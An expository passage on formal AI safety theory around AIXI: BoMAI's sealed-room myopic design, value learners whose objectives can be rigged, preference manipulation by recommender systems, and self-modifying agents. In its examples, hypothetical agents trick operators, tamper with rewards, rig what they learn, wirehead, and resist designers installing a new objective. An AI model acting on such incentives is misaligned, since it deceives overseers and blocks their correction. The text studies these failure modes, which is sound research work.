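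BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. It acts in episodes with a fixed number of steps and plans only for the reward in the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for all remaining steps.

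Suppose BoMAI could persuade the operator to start a company that would eventually control the world's computers. The operator would have to leave the room first, and by then BoMAI would have received all the reward it was planning for, so it would gain nothing from the scheme. AIXI, which plans for its whole lifetime, could still benefit from the later rewards.

BoMAI also leaves exploration to a human mentor, who chooses the actions in some episodes. The mentor is more likely to do so when BoMAI expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In all other episodes, BoMAI follows the best plan according to the single most probable model of the world, whereas AIXI averages over all models. Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's involvement tends to zero, as does any shortfall in BoMAI's reward per episode compared with what the mentor would earn. Both results assume that BoMAI assigns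 nonzero probability to the true environment and to the mentor's true policy.

The design still has a loophole, because BoMAI might model its reward as the number stored in the computer's memory rather than the number the operator typed. As in the camera example, the two hypotheses make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But under the memory hypothesis, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the stored number.

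Cohen and colleagues address it by penalising models that need a lot of memory during an episode. If a model uses $\ell$ memory cells to predict the events of an episode, its initial weight is proportional to

$$\beta^{\ell}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1.$$

A model can use unlimited memory between episodes, when the outside world may affect the room, but memory used during an episode lowers its weight. With $\beta = 0.1$, needing ten extra cells during the episode reduces the weight by a factor of ten billion. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to track those events during the episode, which takes cells that a model can save if its outside world stands still until the door opens.

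The safety theorem concerns benign models. A model is benign if the rewards it predicts correspond to something in the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} \Pr\big[\text{from some episode on, BoMAI always uses a benign model}\big] = 1.$$

"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true environment does. With a strong enough penalty on memory use, BoMAI very probably stops using models that need more memory than the true environment after some time. Its predictions also become accurate for the actions it takes. The models it still uses are therefore accurate and need no more memory than the true environment, so by the assumption they must be benign.

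The memory assumption is the weakest part of the argument, because nobody has proved it for real rooms and computers. Cohen and colleagues found preliminary support for it on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks, where memory use among the better agents increased with the size of the environment. This fits the idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it is indirect evidence about an agent that models an operator and the outside world.

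The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and the setup requires a room from which no information escapes. The theorem gives no date by which BoMAI becomes safe, and the 2021 paper offers only informal reasons to expect safe behavior earlier. BoMAI is also as impractical to run as AIXI.

Inside the room, BoMAI can still influence its teacher. If the operator asks for a cancer treatment, BoMAI has an incentive to propose one that sounds convincing, and the treatment's correctness matters only as far as the operator can judge it. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, because people can test the proposal outside, find its faults and return better informed. Operators could also ask BoMAI in another episode for the best argument against its proposal. This might make them better judges, but no theorem guarantees that they will keep up with the agent, so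 Dai's objection still applies to the work done in the room.

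## An agent whose own objective is learned or rewritten

Dai proposed building the evaluation into the agent instead of relying on an exploitable teacher. Researchers have since designed agents that learn their objective from experience, and studied agents that can rewrite it. As stated, Hutter's theorems do not cover these agents, because in every theorem a policy's score is a single quantity, the sum of the rewards in the percepts. Different candidates for that quantity may have different best policies.

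### Four best policies in one known environment

In this example, an agent knows its environment completely and has 100 cycles. In each cycle, it does A, B or C. Its original objective gives 1 point for every A. After cycle 40, the designers install a new objective that gives 1 point for every B. C earns 0.7 points under both objectives.

| Policy | Original objective | New objective | Objective in force at the time | Average of both objectives |
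|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| Always B | 0 | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| A until cycle 40, then B | 40 | 60 | 100 | 50 |
| Always C | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Each policy is best by one of the four standards. The agent already knows everything about its environment, so it cannot choose between them by learning more. The average also depends on how points under one objective are weighted against points under the other. If each point under the new objective counted three times, always doing B would beat always doing C by 150 to 140, even though the ranking of the policies under each objective would be unchanged.

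If the designers change what the agent maximises, "optimal" is undefined until someone chooses which objective to judge it by. This problem doesn't arise when a teacher rewards A until cycle 40 and B afterwards, because AIXI still maximises the sum of the rewards she gives.

### Dewey's value learners

In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed agents that treat their own objective as something to learn. The designers supply a pool of candidate utility functions, each of which assigns a number to a whole history, and a rule $P(u \mid h)$ that gives the probability of each candidate $u$ after the history $h$. The agent then maximises

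$$V^p = \sum_{h} P(h \mid p) \sum_{u} P(u \mid h)\, u(h),$$

where $h$ ranges over all complete histories that policy $p$ might produce. If a history is worth 10 under a candidate with a probability of 0.3 and 2 under another with a probability of 0.7, it counts as 4.4.

A teacher's praise can be evidence for a candidate objective, but the agent does not add up the praise itself. Hibbard reports in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that Dewey wanted to prevent the reward tampering he expected from reinforcement learning agents.

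Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use the same formula and point out that the inner sum is itself a function of the history:

$$\bar u(h) = \sum_u P(u \mid h)\, u(h)$$

A value learner therefore has one fixed objective, $\bar u$, and the policy that maximises its expected value is Bayes-optimal for $\bar u$. The agent's actions affect the value of $\bar u$ both by changing how well the history scores under each candidate and by changing which candidates the history makes probable. Bayes-optimality does not rule out raising the score in the second way.

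### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Hibbard's proposal addresses the delusion box, with which an agent can replace its own percepts. The agent first finds the most probable model of its environment:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\, 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $q$ is a program that may make random choices, and $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that it produces the observations in $h$ in response to the agent's actions. The agent then computes utility from the internal states of this model $q = \lambda(h)$:

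$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

Each $z$ is a possible sequence of internal states. The history does not determine $z$, so the agent averages over the possibilities.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment has three binary variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. The agent observes $s$ and $v$, and scores a point whenever its action matches the hidden variable $r$. It can infer $r$ because $r$ always equals the previous value of $s$. The agent can also overwrite its observations with any values.

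This agent would lose points by overwriting its observations, because $s$ breaks its usual pattern in 1% of cycles and the agent would no longer see when this happens. After 69 cycles without real observations, the chance that the pattern has held throughout is about one half. The agent's model predicts this loss, so the agent leaves its observations alone.

The incentive to keep observing the environment comes from its randomness. Hibbard notes that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment has no need to keep observing it. He demonstrates his approach with two examples but does not prove that agents of this kind never delude themselves.

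The designers must describe what they care about before the agent has a model. An objective such as "John Smith is healthy" works only if its description matches a structure in the model that the agent eventually learns. Otherwise, the agent fails or has to keep searching. Hibbard accepts that the method will not work in arbitrary environments, so it lacks the generality of Hutter's theorems. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that such a utility function must depend on the entire history, because the model does. New evidence could therefore lead the agent to connect the same description to a different person.

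Planning with the single most probable model also removes AIXI's reason to explore, which comes from comparing several possible environments. Hibbard makes up for this with a planned change of objective. The agent uses a training utility function that rewards learning until cycle $M$, then switches to its mature objective.

### AIXI with a general utility function

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, keep AIXI's mixture and replace the sum of rewards with a utility function $u$ over histories. The value of a policy is its expected utility:

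$$V^p_{\xi,u} = \int u \, dP^p_\xi$$

$P^p_\xi$ is the probability distribution over histories that results when policy $p$ interacts with the mixture. Percepts no longer need to contain a reward.

Not every utility function has an optimal policy. Suppose the agent may press a button once, and pressing it in cycle $t$ has utility $1 - 1/t$. Waiting one more cycle is always better, but never pressing has utility 0, so no policy is optimal. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring $u$ to be continuous, which means that the first $n$ cycles determine the utility of a history ever more precisely as $n$ grows, and prove that an optimal policy then exists.

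A second difficulty is that some programs in the mixture eventually stop producing percepts. The agent could treat this as a chance of death or as a gap in its knowledge. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the agent receives it. The reward in cycle $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$.

If the end means death, always choosing action 1 has a value of 1, and always choosing action 2 has a value of 2/3. An agent that treats the end as ignorance might assume the worst possible continuation. Since no reward is below 1, this adds 2/3 to the value of action 2, for a total of 4/3. This reverses the agent's preference, although the rewards and the environment are the same. The two interpretations give the same values if the lowest possible reward is 0, as in Hutter's original model.

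The pessimistic version has a computational advantage. If a program can approximate both $u$ and the mixture from below, it can also approximate the policy's value from below. AIXItl's programs need such lower bounds for their claims. Wyeth and Hutter note that the property can help prove that AIXItl converges, depending on the strength of its proof system.

Several of AIXI's optimality results carry over. The optimal policy is Bayes-optimal for $u$ by construction. It is also Pareto optimal, because Hutter's proof only requires a policy's value under the mixture to be the weighted average of its values in the individual environments. The convergence of AIXI's predictions does not depend on the objective. The self-optimizing theorem is less useful, because one would have to find a class of environments in which some policy is self-optimizing for $u$. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that objective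 optimality is difficult to prove in such a general setting. These optimality results all require the designers to choose $u$ in advance and never change it.

### When the agent can steer what it learns

Armstrong and colleagues return to agents that learn their objective while acting on it. Their main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. The child earns 10 points for becoming a banker if banking is the right career, but only 1 point for becoming a doctor if medicine is.

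A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment determine how probable each candidate objective is, and the agent's actions only help to reveal those facts. There must be probabilities $P(u \mid \mu)$ such that

$$P(u \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(u \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent cannot change the average of the objectives it expects to learn. From any earlier history $h'$, the weighted average

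$$\sum_h P(h \mid h', p) \sum_u P(u \mid h)\, u$$

must be the same for every policy $p$. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse need not be true. The child's beliefs about the parents make the difference:

- If the parents always agree, asking either of them reveals the same fact, and the process is uninfluenceable.
- If each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. When the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career, but the child cannot tell in advance which parent will give which answer.
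- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child chooses its objective by choosing whom to ask.

An agent can also abuse an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, and its objective is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two objectives so that it scores by losing, which is much easier. Each objective still has a probability of one half, so the average has not changed.

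Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the class of environments is large enough, every unriggable process has the same expected results as some uninfluenceable one, but the equivalent process may be strange. For the child whose parents answer independently, when both parents would say "banker", it uses 1.5 times the banker objective minus 0.5 times the doctor objective.

If the learning process is riggable, the agent may choose a policy that is worse than another available policy under every candidate objective. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever objective is right.

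| Candidate objective | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Banker | 9 | 10 |
| Doctor | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 point in both rows. But the child knows that it will use the banker objective and score 9 if it asks the mother, and use the doctor objective and score 1 if it asks the father. It therefore asks the mother, which is Bayes-optimal for $\bar u$ because $\bar u$ takes the mother's score from the first row and the father's from the second.

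An agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a certain loss. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every riggable process, the agent can be made to accept one by changing which objectives the process's results stand for, without changing the process's structure.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid with the money one step north, the stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step. The standard agent used the objective it had learned, or the average of the two objectives if it had asked nobody. A second, counterfactual agent used the objective the mother would have given if it had gone straight to her, which Armstrong and colleagues took as the correct one.

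| What the agent knows about the answers | Standard agent's best policy | Score by its own objective | Score by the correct objective | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

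In both cases, the standard agent already knows the answer. It makes a detour to hear it in the first case and avoids hearing it in the second, where it does not want that answer.

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to telling an agent to maximise the objective that someone would have written and put in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. If the agent puts its own message in the envelope, it learns nothing about what the person would have written. However, the designers must specify the counterfactual in advance. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while the agent is running to be riggable, which would include a teacher who freely revises the objective in response to the agent.

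### When people's preferences change

The counterfactual method assumes that a correct answer exists. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study cases in which a person's earlier and later selves disagree. They extend the Markov decision process with a variable $\theta$, the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the agent's actions may change $\theta$.

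In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob values each showing at −100 in his natural state and at 100 as a conspiracy theorist. No policy is optimal under both reward functions, and Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous.

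Suppose the system acts for ten steps, Bob starts in his natural state, and doing nothing is always worth 0. The table applies their eight notions of optimality to this case. $H$ is the number of steps, and the formulas leave out the expectation over random events.

| Notion | What the system maximises | Result for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$ | Always show (−100 + 900 = 800) | Rewards making people easier to please |
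| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(a_t)$ | Always show (1,000) | Ignores all earlier selves |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(a_t)$ | Never show | Can lock in the first preferences |
| Natural shifts | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \text{inaction})\, R_\theta(a_t)$ | Never show | Cannot aim to improve on how preferences would change anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, without changing how $\theta$ develops | Never show | Often permits only inaction |
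| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$ for the current step only | Never show | Overlooks later harm |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(a_t)$ for a chosen $\theta^*$ | Depends on $\theta^*$ | Someone must choose $\theta^*$ |
| ParetoUD | No $R_\theta$ may prefer inaction, and no remaining policy may be better for one $R_\theta$ without being worse for another | Never show | Often permits only inaction |

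According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning implicitly maximise real-time reward, because people click according to their current preferences. An AIXI with a human teacher does the same if she bases each reward on her judgement at the time. One could include $\theta$ in the state of the environment, much as a teacher's changing rule becomes part of one fixed law. Carroll and colleagues note that this would not settle which $\theta$ should be used to evaluate the outcome.

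Using the initial reward doesn't remove the incentive to influence people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that maximises his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he then values every step at −10. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, an assistant with the same objective keeps him one.

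Planning further ahead has mixed effects. With real-time reward, influencing Bob yields a net gain only from the third step on, so a shorter horizon protects him. But a myopic system will show clickbait, which people like at first and later distrust, whereas a system with a longer horizon takes the later loss into account. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in a class of simple cases with one irreversible change of preferences, a system with a long enough horizon will cause the change if doing so raises the average real-time reward enough.

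The mathematics alone cannot show which kinds of influence are acceptable. If the system recommended exercise that Bob disliked at first and later valued, the numbers could be the same, but many people would want the influence to continue. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive notion of optimality for changing preferences. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help one another acceptably without one.

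### Agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent might also change its objective by editing its own program. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models this by giving every action two parts, one that affects the world and one that selects the utility function or policy the agent will use in the next cycle. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification here, because a policy already specifies how the agent responds to every possible history.

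Let $u_t$ be the utility function at time $t$, $h_k$ the history after cycle $k$, and $\gamma$ a discount factor below 1. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways to value the future:

$$V^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbf{E}_{\text{old}} \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)$$

$$V^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbf{E}_{\text{old}} \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)$$

$$V^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbf{E}_{\text{new}} \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)$$

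The subscript "old" means that the agent predicts its future actions as if it would keep its present policy, and "new" means that it predicts them from the policy the rewrite would install. The hedonistic agent scores each future cycle by the utility function it will have then, while the other two agents use their present one.

Suppose a chess-playing agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, playing without the bug earns an average of 0.5 per cycle, for a total discounted value of 5. After the rewrite, the agent would have no reason to play well and would earn only 0.1 per cycle under its original utility function.

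- The hedonistic agent values the rewrite at 10, because it expects a utility of 1 in every cycle. It rewrites itself.
- The ignorant agent values both options at 5, because it expects to go on playing as before. It is indifferent and may rewrite itself by accident.
- The realistic agent values the rewrite at 1 and honest play at 5. It leaves its utility function alone.

Everitt and colleagues prove that only the realistic value function reliably preserves the original objective. If the agent's first policy is optimal under this function, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function in the situations the agent reaches. Hibbard had already proved that some optimal policy never modifies itself, but according to Everitt and colleagues, his result also holds for ignorant agents. Their own theorem covers every optimal policy, though it still allows harmless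 rewrites, such as one that makes the program faster.

AIXI resembles the ignorant agent, because in Hutter's model actions never affect the agent's own program. On a real computer, such an agent could damage its own hardware without foreseeing the consequences. The realistic agent would foresee them, but the theorem about it covers only changes to the utility function. A realistic agent whose utility is its reward may still tamper with the percepts that contain the reward.

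Preserving the original objective also has disadvantages. In the 100-cycle example, a realistic agent that started with the original objective would expect 40 points if it let the designers install the new one and 100 if it stopped them, so it would resist the correction. If value learning worked by replacing the agent's utility function from time to time, a realistic agent would want to stop learning. It might also rewrite itself to stop exploring. Thompson sampling, for example, usually lowers the utility the agent expects, so a realistic agent may abandon it and lose the long-run guarantee that comes with it.

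In 2011, Orseau and Ring studied self-modification in AIXI-like agents, using value functions that Everitt and colleagues describe as equivalent to the realistic one. Orseau and Ring also considered the Simpleton Gambit, in which the environment offers the agent a reward for turning itself into a much simpler program. A realistic reward maximiser should accept if the promised reward is high enough. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that percepts do not depend on the agent's modifications. A teacher who reads the agent's code can violate that assumption.

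The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 2000s, searches for proofs while it acts and rewrites its program only after proving that the change will increase its expected future utility. The proof must use the machine's current utility function, even if the change would replace that function. The chess agent's rewrite would fail this test because it lowers expected utility from 5 to 1 under the agent's current function. Like AIXItl, the Gödel machine cannot use an improvement whose value it cannot prove. If its initial utility function is wrong, proving that a rewrite serves that function does not protect the designers.

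### AIXI as part of its own environment

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows which actions will rewrite it. An agent that had to learn this would need to model itself as part of the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) treats joint AIXI as the most direct way to build such an agent. Joint AIXI uses one universal distribution to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts.

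In AIXI's mixture, a hypothesis gains weight only by predicting percepts, but in joint AIXI it also gains weight by predicting the agent's actions. A hypothesis that predicts actions well can therefore retain its influence even if it is worse at predicting percepts.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail to learn even a trivial environment, where each percept repeats the action before it. For some sequences of actions, the distribution behind joint AIXI gives the correct percepts a total probability that tends to zero. Ordinary AIXI's predictions do become accurate in this environment.

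The universal distribution's probabilities for the next symbol may add up to less than one, because some programs stop. If the agent rescales them to add up to one, its predictions become accurate in every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes, as long as the interaction never ends. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to random environments, but the question is open. Their proof that some sequences of actions prevent learning lets an adversary choose the actions, so it leaves open whether joint AIXI would ever choose them itself.

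Wyeth and Hutter compare joint AIXI with three other designs, including Self-AIXI and Orseau and Ring's most extreme model of embedded intelligence. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, but its guarantees require an optimal policy to be among the policies it considers. In Orseau and Ring's model, the agent is only a set of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter suspect this model assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

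Wyeth and Hutter prefer the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle. But this agent still has unlimited computing power, so they consider it unclear how the theory would apply to an agent that improves its own program.
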